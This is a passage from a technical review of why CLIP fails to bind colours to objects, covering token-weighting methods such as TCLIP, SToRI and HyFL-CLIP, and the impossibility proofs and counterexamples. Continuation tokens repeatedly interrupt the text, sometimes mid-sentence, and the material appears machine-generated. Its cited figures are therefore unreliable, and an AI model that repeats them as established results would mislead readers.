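$D$ is positive if the text encoder favours the first colour and the cat is the larger animal. Abbasi and colleagues found that CLIP favours objects mentioned first and also favours large objects. Two models that don't represent which colour belongs to which animal could therefore match some captions correctly. Equal contributions would remove this accidental advantage and set $D$ to zero.

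Naming the smaller animal first exposes the shortcut. "A white dog and a black cat" means the same as prompt A, but in this model $D$ becomes negative and the wrong caption scores higher. A model that connects each colour with its animal should do equally well with either order.

Khan and Lee plan better word weights for future versions of TCLIP. These could correct the impression that "black" counts as much as "cat", but they could not show whether CLIP connects "black" with the cat.

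### How far phrases are sums of concepts

The encoder in the last example is a simplification, but there is evidence that CLIP's text vectors come fairly close to it. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, approximated the vector for a phrase such as "a black cat" by a sum:

$$u(\text{black cat})=u_0+u_{\text{black}}+u_{\text{cat}}+r_{\text{black,cat}}$$

Here $u_0$ is the average vector of all phrases in a set. To get $u_{\text{black}}$, they average the vectors of all phrases containing "black", such as "black cat", "black dog" and "black car", and subtract $u_0$. They call the result an "ideal word". The remainder $r$ is the difference between the phrase's vector and the sum, and their approximation leaves it out.

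They tested the sums on photos labelled with an attribute and an object. On MIT-States, a dataset with 28,175 possible pairs, CLIP found the correct pair for 7.7% of photos with the full phrase vectors and 11.5% with the sums, which need only 360 vectors. On a dataset of shoes, using the sums lowered accuracy from 12.4% to 10.8%. So when the task is to describe one object, leaving out the remainder reduces accuracy only a little, and can even raise it.

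The remainder still matters for some phrases. In "green house", "house" changes the meaning of "green", but in the sum "green" keeps its usual colour meaning. Trager and colleagues therefore got different pictures from an image generator when they used the sum. They also proved that vectors of this kind are exact sums only if the parts of the description are statistically independent given the image, under the model's probabilities.

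None of their classification tests required a model to match two colours with two objects. In a photo of a single black cat, "black" can't belong to anything else. To extend the result to the longer prompt, suppose its vector is the sum of the vectors for "black cat" and "white dog". The difference between the two prompts is then

$$t_A-t_B=r_{\text{black,cat}}+r_{\text{white,dog}}-r_{\text{white,cat}}-r_{\text{black,dog}}$$

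All the ideal words cancel out, leaving only the remainders. A sum of phrases can therefore preserve which colour goes with which animal, information that a sum of separate words loses. The remainders may be a small part of each vector, but they could be enough because CLIP's scale strongly amplifies differences between scores.

### An impossibility argument and its assumptions

Kang and colleagues argue that the problem comes from CLIP's geometry. According to their proof, no model that represents images and texts as vectors of length 1 and compares them by cosine can both recognise objects and represent which attribute belongs to which object. They make the same argument for spatial relations and negation.

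The proof starts with an image of two objects. It looks for the vector that is as similar as possible to the vectors of both objects and as dissimilar as possible to those of all others. If the vectors of all the objects roughly cancel out when added up, this is the scaled sum of the two objects' vectors:

$$i(\text{cat, dog})=\frac{i(\text{cat})+i(\text{dog})}{\|i(\text{cat})+i(\text{dog})\|}$$

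Next, the proof adds colours. An image of a black cat should be close to the typical image of a cat, but shifted towards the text vector for "black":

$$i(\text{black cat})=(1-\delta)\,i(\text{cat})+p\,t(\text{black})$$

Here $\delta$ is small and $p$ is the size of the shift, which is the same for the dog if "black" is equally typical of both animals. Adding the vectors for "black cat" and "white dog" gives the same four terms as adding those for "white cat" and "black dog", so the two images would have identical vectors.

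The conclusion follows from these formulas, but an ideal model does not have to satisfy them. Kang and colleagues require only that an image of a cat and a dog be closer to "cat" than to the name of an absent object. Many vectors meet this requirement, and the proof uses the one that maximises a particular combination of similarities.

The assumption about the shift is even more important. It says that black fur changes the vectors of a cat and a dog in the same direction, so the remainder $r$ is zero. Kang and colleagues added random noise to the shift and found that the two images still had a cosine of about 1. But a trained model could learn a specific, useful difference between a black cat and a black dog, which random noise does not represent. Their condition also requires only that the cosine be below 1, so a value close to 1 can meet it.

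A small counterexample shows that the geometry allows both abilities. Suppose a direction $k$ is perpendicular to all the concept vectors. Photo A and prompt A each have a component of 0.1 along $k$, and photo B and prompt B each have a component of −0.1. Shortening the rest of each vector slightly keeps its length at 1. The shared parts contribute the same amount to all four scores, while the extra parts add 0.01 to each correct score and subtract 0.01 from each wrong one. At CLIP's scale of 100, this difference of 0.02 makes the correct prompt 7.4 times as likely as the swapped one. The two photo vectors still have a cosine of 0.98, and object recognition hardly changes. A model for thousands of objects and attributes would need many such directions, so the length of the vectors could still limit how well this works.

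Experiments with CLIP also contradict the claim that the two images have identical vectors. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* trained linear classifiers to predict the colour of a given object from a single vector, using pictures and descriptions of two simple shapes. On combinations of colour and shape absent from the training data, the classifiers were right for 96% of image vectors and 100% of text vectors. The fairer baseline is about 50%, the accuracy expected from knowing the two colours but not which belongs to which shape, rather than the 12% expected from guessing among all eight colours.

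Yet when CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with swapped colours, it was right only 56% of the time. In terms of $D$, both the images and the texts differ, but the two differences are nearly perpendicular.

To test this explanation, the researchers multiplied the text vectors by a learned matrix $M$ and left CLIP itself unchanged. This turns the difference between the texts towards the difference between the images:

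$$D_M=(v_A-v_B)\cdot M(t_A-t_B)$$

They trained the matrix with swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy on new combinations rose from 58% to 95% for simple shapes, and from 50% to 94% for computer-generated animals. At least for attributes in simple scenes, this contradicts Kang and colleagues' claim that projecting CLIP's vectors differently cannot solve the problem.

The improvement was smaller on real photos. A matrix trained on COCO raised accuracy from 62% to 74% on the swapped captions in SugarCrepe, and from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribute test. It also slightly lowered accuracy at classifying single objects. CLIP may store the connections less clearly for complex scenes, or a single matrix may not be enough to align them.

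### Weighting and binding are separate faults

Unequal contributions neither cause the binding problem nor prove that a model has it. An encoder that averages word vectors weights all the words equally, but it cannot represent which words belong together. Conversely, the counterexample with the direction $k$ would work even if nouns made up most of the text vector.

The two faults can still interact. If replacing "black" with "white" hardly changes the text vector, then $t_A$ and $t_B$ are close together, which limits how large $D$ can be. The colours need some influence on the vector before CLIP can use their arrangement, but increasing that influence doesn't by itself ensure that CLIP matches each colour to the right animal.

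Training results fit this distinction. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) compares several versions of CLIP. One, CLIP-CAE, is trained to focus more on words for attributes and relations. It did worse on ARO's attribute test than a version with ordinary further training. The paper suggests that CLIP-CAE lacks a way to learn which attribute belongs to which object. The paper's own model, designed to learn these connections, did 2.3% better than the version with ordinary training.

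*Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures separately how well models recognise individual concepts and how well they combine them. In one of its tests, OpenCLIP's accuracy was 41.34% when the concepts appeared independently and 28.79% when the model had to handle them together. SigLIP 2's accuracy fell similarly, from 33.73% to 18.89%. CE-CLIP, a version with extra training for compositional prompts, was more accurate when handling the concepts together (49.90%) than when they appeared independently (38.49%). The two abilities therefore don't always improve together.

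Strengthening objects in the image embedding has brought only small gains. In *Compositional Image-Text Matching and Retrieval by Grounding Entities*, Vongala, Srivastava and Košecká (2025) used an object detector to find the things a caption names. They encoded each one separately and added its vector to the whole image's vector, weighted by how well it matched the text. Matching accuracy rose by an average of 1.5%. This improvement is weak evidence of better binding, because the matching tests change the subject, verb or object of a sentence, and even a model that ignores word order could solve many of them.

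It is also hard to tell which attribute belongs to which object by comparing the words' own vectors. Hong and colleagues measured the distances between attribute and object vectors in the text encoders of image generators and found that the distances for correct and incorrect pairs overlapped considerably.

### Why training may leave binding unsolved

*Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem through CLIP's training objective. In their theory, an image and its caption arise from a shared hidden cause, roughly the content of the scene. The caption is generated token by token, and each token depends on the scene and the tokens before it. Earlier theories treated the caption as a single unit, so they could not represent a swap of two words.

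They first prove that, with unlimited data and under certain mathematical conditions, encoders that minimise the training loss recover the shared content. They then prove that a second text encoder can reach the same loss without being able to distinguish certain captions. Their example uses the same animals. The sentences "a white cat and a black dog play" and "a black dog and a white cat play" mean the same, so an encoder may reasonably give them the same vector. Writing only the main words, the two orders are

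$$[\text{white, cat, black, dog}]\qquad[\text{black, dog, white, cat}]$$

The mixture "white dog, black cat" takes its first and third words from the first list and its second and fourth from the second. The flawed encoder gives it the same vector too. Chen and colleagues prove similar results for replacing a word and for adding one, such as "no" before "flowers".

An encoder can treat the harmless reordering as equivalent without making this mistake. Chen and colleagues prove only that an encoder that does both exists, and they acknowledge that their theory can't predict which encoder training will produce. The flawed encoder also seems to need training data in which the swapped scenes are rare. If photos of both arrangements were common and had different vectors, a single text vector could not match both perfectly. The theory does not depend on how much each token contributes, so it gives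 no reason to expect equal contributions to prevent the mistake.

Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that CLIP's text encoder is only partly like the flawed one. They measured the distance between captions and their swapped versions on a scale that normally runs from 0 for indistinguishable groups to 2 for perfectly separable ones. The distance was 1.06 before training with swapped captions and 1.91 afterwards. They regard the lower value as a sign that the flawed encoder exists. Under the usual definition, however, 1.06 means that a classifier could tell the two groups apart about 76% of the time, so CLIP's text vectors already contain much of the difference, which agrees with the linear classifier results.

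CLIP's design doesn't prevent it from learning to distinguish captions with swapped colours. When Burapacheep and colleagues trained it further on only 1,400 image-caption pairs of this kind, its group score rose from 11.67% to 63.00%. But its group score on Winoground, which tests more varied changes of word order, fell from 9.00% to 6.25%. The model had learned something about colours in this kind of caption without gaining a general understanding of sentence structure.

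### A scorer that reads all the maps together

Kang and colleagues propose keeping the information in the heatmaps but replacing the way CLIP calculates its score. For each image and prompt, they build a matrix of cosines, which they call a dense cosine similarity map, with up to 30 rows for the text tokens and 197 columns for the patches and [CLS]. A small neural network with two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, then computes a single score from the matrix, while CLIP itself stays unchanged.

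In the example, such a network could learn that the rows for neighbouring words such as "black" and "cat" should match the same patches. For the swapped prompt, "white" would match the dog's patches while "cat" would match the cat's, and the network could detect this mismatch as an error. A person makes the same comparison when looking at the separate maps.

Kang and colleagues noticed that the matrices for correct and incorrect sentences often looked much alike, and that relation words such as "left of" mostly added misleading information. So they replace the row for each relation word with a row of random numbers that is the same for every image. This row serves as a label for the relation, and the network learns from examples what the label means.

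They trained one version of the network on computer-generated scenes and another on COCO photos, each with around 20,000 examples. The table compares both with CLIP ViT-B/16, which supplied the matrices.

| Test | Guessing (%) | CLIP (%) | Trained on generated scenes (%) | Trained on COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-bind (attributes of simple shapes) | 25.0 | 20.2 | 31.0 | 39.9 |
| Natural Colors (colours of objects) | 50.0 | 63.1 | 93.6 | 95.7 |
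| ARO (attributes in photos) | 50.0 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 68.1 |
| WhatsUp (spatial relations) | 25.0 | 30.5 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| NegBench, COCO photos (negation) | 25.0 | 41.5 | 38.8 | 48.6 |

The biggest improvement was on spatial relations, where the columns of the matrix preserve the position of each patch. CLEVR-bind remained difficult, although CLIP had scored below chance. On ARO, NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained with swapped captions, scored 72.4%, higher than either version of the new network. This is further evidence that a model can improve at binding while still comparing just two vectors.

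Much of the gain on relations comes from the fixed rows. Without them, the version trained on generated scenes fell from 62.6% to 48.6% on WhatsUp. A row of random numbers was therefore more useful to the network than CLIP's own similarities for "left" and other relation words. This may be partly because a small network learns a constant label more easily, and because words with similar meanings share a row. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into TCLIP's separate maps for "left" and "right".

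To check whether CLIP could achieve the same without the matrix, Kang and colleagues trained it further on the generated scenes and, separately, trained a network to score its two final vectors. Neither approach scored above 26% on WhatsUp. This supports using the matrix for spatial relations, but they did not repeat the comparison for attributes, where the learned matrix $M$ and further training on swapped colours both worked.

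The method has been less successful with natural captions. On SugarCrepe captions with swapped objects, CLIP scored 60.2%, and a version of the new network that uses a language model to simplify the captions scored 63.8%. The network also made CLIP worse at recognising single objects. Accuracy on a flower dataset fell from 67.7% to 43.7% with the version trained on COCO.

The new network takes the token-patch matrix as input, so it uses the matrix's maps to compute its score. As with *ABE-CLIP*, however, explaining the new score does not explain CLIP's own score.

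## Changing the weight of individual words

If the words in a prompt contribute unequally, we can give each word its own weight. A weight used in an explanation scales the word's heatmap without changing CLIP's score, so it should match the word's actual effect on that score. A weight used in the text encoder changes the text vector and therefore the score.

### Where a weight could enter TCLIP

Khan and Lee plan to account for unequal contributions by "weighting the initial token embeddings" according to the size of CLIP's attention weights. They don't say at which step they would apply this weighting, and the result depends on the step.

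Suppose word $i$ gets a positive weight $w_i$. If TCLIP multiplies the word's projected vector $T_i$ by this weight before scaling the rows to length 1, the weight cancels out:

$$\frac{w_iT_i}{\|w_iT_i\|}=\frac{T_i}{\|T_i\|}$$

If TCLIP applies the weight after the scaling, it multiplies every value in the word's heatmap by that weight, so $S'_{ij}=w_iS_{ij}$ and the relative values stay the same. If the software then stretches each map to the full colour range, a reader will see no difference.

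The weight does matter when TCLIP combines maps, such as the maps for "hot" and "dog" in "hot dog". Suppose a photo shows a campfire and a sausage in a bun. A patch of fire has a similarity of 0.30 to "hot" and 0.10 to "dog", and a patch of food has a similarity of 0.12 to "hot" and 0.28 to "dog". A plain average gives both patches 0.20. If "dog" counts three times as much as "hot", the fire gets 0.15 and the food gets 0.24.

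Weights also matter if a reader compares several maps on one colour scale, but the background values can then distort the comparison. In the invented example of the black cat and the white dog, "cat" had a similarity of 0.16 even to the background. Reducing the map for "black" to a thirtieth, in line with the word's effect on the score, would make its brightest patch much darker than the background in the map for "cat". Subtracting each map's lowest value before applying the weight would avoid this.

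Read literally, "initial token embeddings" could also mean the vectors $h_i^0$ that enter the text encoder's first layer. Scaling these changes the encoding, but not in proportion to the weight. CLIP normalises each state before the attention step, which removes the state's overall size, so the first attention step produces the same output as before. CLIP then adds this output to the state that has kept its new size:

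$$h_i=w_ih_i^0+\text{output of the attention step}$$

A weight of 0.5 doubles the information from other words relative to the word's own vector. Halving the input for "dog" in "a black dog" could therefore make its state relatively more "black" instead of halving the influence of "dog". TCLIP would also have to run the encoder twice, first to get the attention weights and then to apply them. The heatmaps would come from the second run, while CLIP's score comes from the first.

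### Which weights match the score

Applying the weights after the scaling is the most sensible of these options, but attention is a poor source for the weights. *CLIP Tricks You* found that the instruction received slightly more of the end token's attention than the phrase for the object. Without [SOS] and [EOS], which TCLIP discards, the instruction's share would be 52%. If these averages held for "Please segment the player wearing green cleats", "please" and "segment" would get about 26% each and the other five words just under 10% each. Equal weights would give every word 14%, so using attention would shift weight away from the words that identify the player.

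The word-deletion tests in *Grad-ECLIP*, in which last-layer attention did worst, included a variant of the method that ignores attention and uses only value vectors and gradients. Removing the words this variant ranked highest reduced average retrieval accuracy to 0.112 for finding images and 0.211 for finding captions, close to the full method's results and far better than those for last-layer attention. Most of the useful information about word importance therefore seems to come from the gradients and value vectors. Another alternative to attention, M2IB, searches for a compressed representation that preserves the match, but it did less well, reducing accuracy only to 0.214 and 0.426.

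Khan and Lee wanted to avoid gradients because of their memory use, but computing them adds little time. *Grad-ECLIP* needed 0.0165 seconds per image, compared with 0.0117 for raw attention on the same hardware. Deleting words one at a time requires no gradients. It takes seven more runs of the text encoder for a seven-word prompt, while TCLIP already runs the model 25 times. Unlike attention, deletion can give a word a negative value, but it underestimates the contribution of redundant words.

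*Grad-ECLIP* also compared the heatmap for a phrase with different combinations of the heatmaps for its words, using 60 COCO images. For an adjective and a noun that both fitted the image, adding the word maps gave an average cosine similarity of 0.975 to the phrase's map, compared with 0.962 for taking the higher value at each point and 0.787 for multiplying. Adding is therefore a reasonable choice, although maps without negative values can easily have a high cosine similarity. The result may not carry over to TCLIP, whose maps don't use gradients.

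### Changing attention inside the encoder

SToRI (Semantic Token Reweighting for Interpretable text embeddings) puts the weights into CLIP itself. Its designers, Kim and colleagues, are a different group from the one that measured attention sinks in Stable Diffusion's encoder. The relevance loss of Paiss and colleagues changes the image or the prompt to make neglected words count more, whereas SToRI changes how the encoder reads a fixed prompt. It multiplies each token's attention by a weight $w_n$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

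$$\hat a_{m,n}=\frac{w_n\exp(q_m\cdot k_n)}{\sum_{j\le m}w_j\exp(q_m\cdot k_j)}=\frac{w_n\,a_{m,n}}{\sum_{j\le m}w_j\,a_{m,j}}$$

Here $a_{m,n}$ is CLIP's original attention from position $m$ to position $n$, and the first form leaves out the usual division by $\sqrt d$. Only the prompt's own tokens have adjustable weights, while [SOS] and [EOS] keep a weight of 1.

The next table applies the formula to the invented attention head used earlier for "a black dog".

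| Token | All weights 1 | "black" 2 | All three words 2 | "a" 2.5, "black" 1, "dog" 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SOS] | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| "a" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| "black" | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| "dog" | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| [EOS] | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Doubling the weight of "black" raises its attention from 0.10 to 0.18. About three quarters of the increase comes from [SOS], and "dog" loses only 0.01. Doubling the weights of all three words keeps their attention in the same proportions but moves attention from [SOS] to the words. Giving all words the same weight therefore has no effect only if that weight is 1.

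With all weights set to 1, "dog" still gets almost four times as much attention as "a". The last column shows the unequal weights that would give the three words equal attention. A head with a different attention pattern would need different weights, but SToRI uses the same weight for a token in every head and layer it changes. Even with equal attention, the words would not contribute equally, because their value vectors differ.

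Kim and colleagues usually applied the weights from the seventh layer on. Starting at another intermediate layer gave similar results, but applying the weights at only one layer had hardly any effect, which suggests that the later layers cancelled out the change. When they applied the weights from the first layer, the results changed abruptly as a word's weight approached zero. They suggest that this happens because the word then has no influence at all on the encoder's output. When the weights start later, other tokens still carry information from the word that they received in the earlier layers.

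This could make SToRI less effective for some words. In Quantmeyer and colleagues' experiment, the information about "no" had mostly moved out of that word's position by layer 4. Lowering the weight of "no" from layer 7 on might therefore have little effect, while changing the weight of the full stop could affect the negation.

### What the learned weights mean

SToRI can learn its weights from labelled images. Kim and colleagues kept CLIP fixed and adjusted only the weights, so that each image matched the description of its own category better than the descriptions of other categories. In one example, they trained the weights to tell a blue-headed vireo from a warbling vireo, and "striped" received a high weight in the blue-headed vireo's description. When the other bird was a white-eyed vireo, which also has striped wings, "striped" received a low weight and "grey" a high one.

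The description was the same in both cases, so the weights show which words help to separate two categories. They do not show how much each word contributes to CLIP's original vector. The formula makes this difference clear. For one head at [EOS], the effect of slightly raising a word's weight from 1 is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial\log w_i}=a_i\,g\cdot(v_i-o)$$

where $v_i$ is the word's value vector, $o$ is the head's output and $g$ is the direction in which changing that output raises the score. The product $a_i\,g\cdot v_i$ is the one that gradient methods use to estimate the word's contribution. The formula subtracts $a_i\,g\cdot o$, because extra attention to one word takes attention away from the other tokens.

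In the invented head, "dog" added 0.12 to the match with the image. With the image vector as $g$, the effect of raising the weight of "dog" is only 0.004, because its value vector matches this image only slightly better than the head's average output does. For "black", the effect is 0.30. So a word can contribute a lot to the score even though training would do little to increase its weight.

Some of the learned weights are hard to interpret. In one description, the full stop got a high weight. In the comparison of the two vireos, "bird" was prominent only in the blue-headed vireo's description, while "reo", a piece of "vireo", was more prominent in the warbling vireo's. Kim and colleagues think that training also emphasises such tokens when doing so helps separate the categories. The full stop may carry more meaning than it seems to, since its state can contain information from the words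 before it.

Kim and colleagues checked whether SToRI benefits simply from having more adjustable numbers by adding five nonsense tokens, such as "sks", to the end of every description. The extra weights didn't help. With 16 training images per category, accuracy fell from 97.42% to 97.30% on Caltech101, a set of object photos, and from 79.54% to 79.11% on SUN397, a set of scenes. But the test doesn't show that the weights on real words reflect their meaning. Shuffling the learned weights among the words of each description would test this more directly.

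The next table compares SToRI with TaskRes, which adds a learned vector to each category's text vector and is therefore harder to interpret. The figures are average accuracies over six datasets with ViT-L/14, and both methods used the same descriptions.

| Training images per category | SToRI (%) | TaskRes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.01 | 81.70 |
| 2 | 83.28 | 82.95 |
| 4 | 84.22 | 84.41 |
| 8 | 85.62 | 85.89 |
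| 16 | 86.79 | 87.24 |

Adjusting only the word weights worked about as well as TaskRes, which adds a free vector, although TaskRes did slightly better with more training images. The comparison doesn't include the same descriptions with all weights left at 1, so it doesn't show how much the learned weights improved accuracy.

### Searching with adjustable weights

Users can also set SToRI's weights themselves. Kim and colleagues tested this on photos of faces with prompts such as "a photo of a woman with blonde hair, wearing eyeglasses". They changed the weight of one attribute and measured average precision, which is higher when images with that attribute appear earlier in the results. The weights had the intended effect, though it was modest. A weight of 1.5 raised average precision from 0.752 to 0.773, and a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 0.709. On photos of birds, the same weights raised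 it from 0.154 to 0.183 and lowered it to 0.116.

The effect of a weight depends on the other weights. When one attribute had a weight of 2 and another a weight of 1.5, average precision rose by 0.024 for the first but by only 0.003 for the second. A weight of 1.5 used alone had raised average precision by 0.021.

For the prompt about the woman, Kim and colleagues also lowered the weight of "with blonde hair" to zero and raised the weight of "wearing eyeglasses" to 2. Women with glasses then ranked about equally high whether or not they were blonde. The weights applied only from the seventh layer on, so [EOS] seems to get much of its information about hair colour in those later layers.

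Kim and colleagues compared SToRI, which scales attention, with an adapted form of prompt weighting, a technique from image generation that scales token states. The effect of prompt weighting levelled off below a weight of 0.5 and above 1.5, and very high weights weakened the emphasis. They suspect that the scaled states become larger than those the encoder saw in training. SToRI avoids this because attention to a word cannot exceed 1.

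### Weights that apply only during training

Training can also change how much words count without adding weights to the finished model. DeBias-CLIP, the model from *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, did this by changing the training captions. *HyFL-CLIP* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead weighted tokens in the training loss. It further trained OpenCLIP on long captions and placed its vectors in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits hierarchies of general and specific concepts.

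During training, each caption token gets a weight based on its distance $d$ from the vector of the matching image:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\exp(-d(t_k,v)/\tau)}{\sum_m\exp(-d(t_m,v)/\tau)}$$

Here $t_k$ is the vector of token $k$, $v$ is the image vector, and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the closest tokens. The model uses these weights to combine the token vectors into a summary, in which vectors farther from the centre of the space also count more. The loss then pushes the caption's vector into a cone-shaped region around the summary's direction. The same procedure applies to image patches.

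The loss therefore depends on the last-layer states of individual words, which CLIP's loss does not use. But when HyFL-CLIP searches for images, it compares only the vectors of the whole caption and the whole image. The weights $\alpha_k$ measure how close each word is to the image, not how much it contributes to the caption's vector.

When Jang and colleagues removed the part of the loss that uses the summaries, average retrieval accuracy fell from 69.8% to 69.3%. Most of this difference came from a 4-point drop in one of the 12 results, on COCO's short captions. On the four sets of long captions, the average difference was about 0.1 points. This part of the loss helped more when the researchers altered the captions, for example by removing words or shuffling sentences. These changes reduced accuracy by 32.4% with it and by 35.6% without it. None of these tests compared $\alpha_k$ with equal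 weights, so the benefit could come from the cone or from using any summary at all, rather than from the weights.

HyFL-CLIP's largest reported advantage needs checking. With half of the words randomly removed, its average accuracy was 70.20%, compared with 58.75% for HiMo-CLIP, another model for long captions. With 30% removed, HyFL-CLIP had 70.19% and HiMo-CLIP had 68.93%, a lead of only 1.3 points. Removing more words should make the task harder, so HyFL-CLIP's two nearly identical figures may come from the same setting.

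A more direct test used captions of street scenes in which a language model had replaced one word, such as "yellow" with "green" for a traffic light. HyFL-CLIP gave the original caption a higher score in 62.07% of cases. The other three models did so in 53% to 54% of cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so one wrong word in a long caption did not reliably lower their scores. Jang and colleagues attribute HyFL-CLIP's better result to the summaries but did not repeat the test without them.

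The only evidence about the token weights is visual. In a few example captions, training with the summaries put more weight on words such as "street" and "bicycles", while training without the summaries gave more even weights. Jang and colleagues did not test whether removing the highlighted words lowered the score.

They drew the same kind of picture for HiMo-CLIP, but that model has no token weights of its own. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiMo-CLIP*, worked only with the vectors of whole captions. For each training batch, they found the directions in which the caption vectors varied most and kept enough of them to account for 90% of the variation. They then trained each image to match both the full caption vector $u$ and a simplified version:

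$$u'=\bar u+P^{\top}P(u-\bar u)$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average caption vector in the batch, and the rows of $P$ are the directions that Wu and colleagues kept. They explain that "tinted windows" may matter most in a batch of similar trucks, while "Ford F250" may matter most in a batch of different vehicles. This resembles how SToRI's weights changed for the vireos, but HiMo-CLIP never assigns the directions to words, so the truck example is an illustration rather than a measured result.

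The HiMo-CLIP paper tested whether adding the second half of a caption raises its score with the matching image. It did in 72.5% of cases for CLIP, 35.0% for Long-CLIP and 97.9% for HiMo-CLIP. Without the simplified vectors, HiMo-CLIP's figure was 91.0%, so these vectors account for a small part of its lead over Long-CLIP. However, all the added text was correct, so a model that gave every longer caption a higher score would also pass this test.
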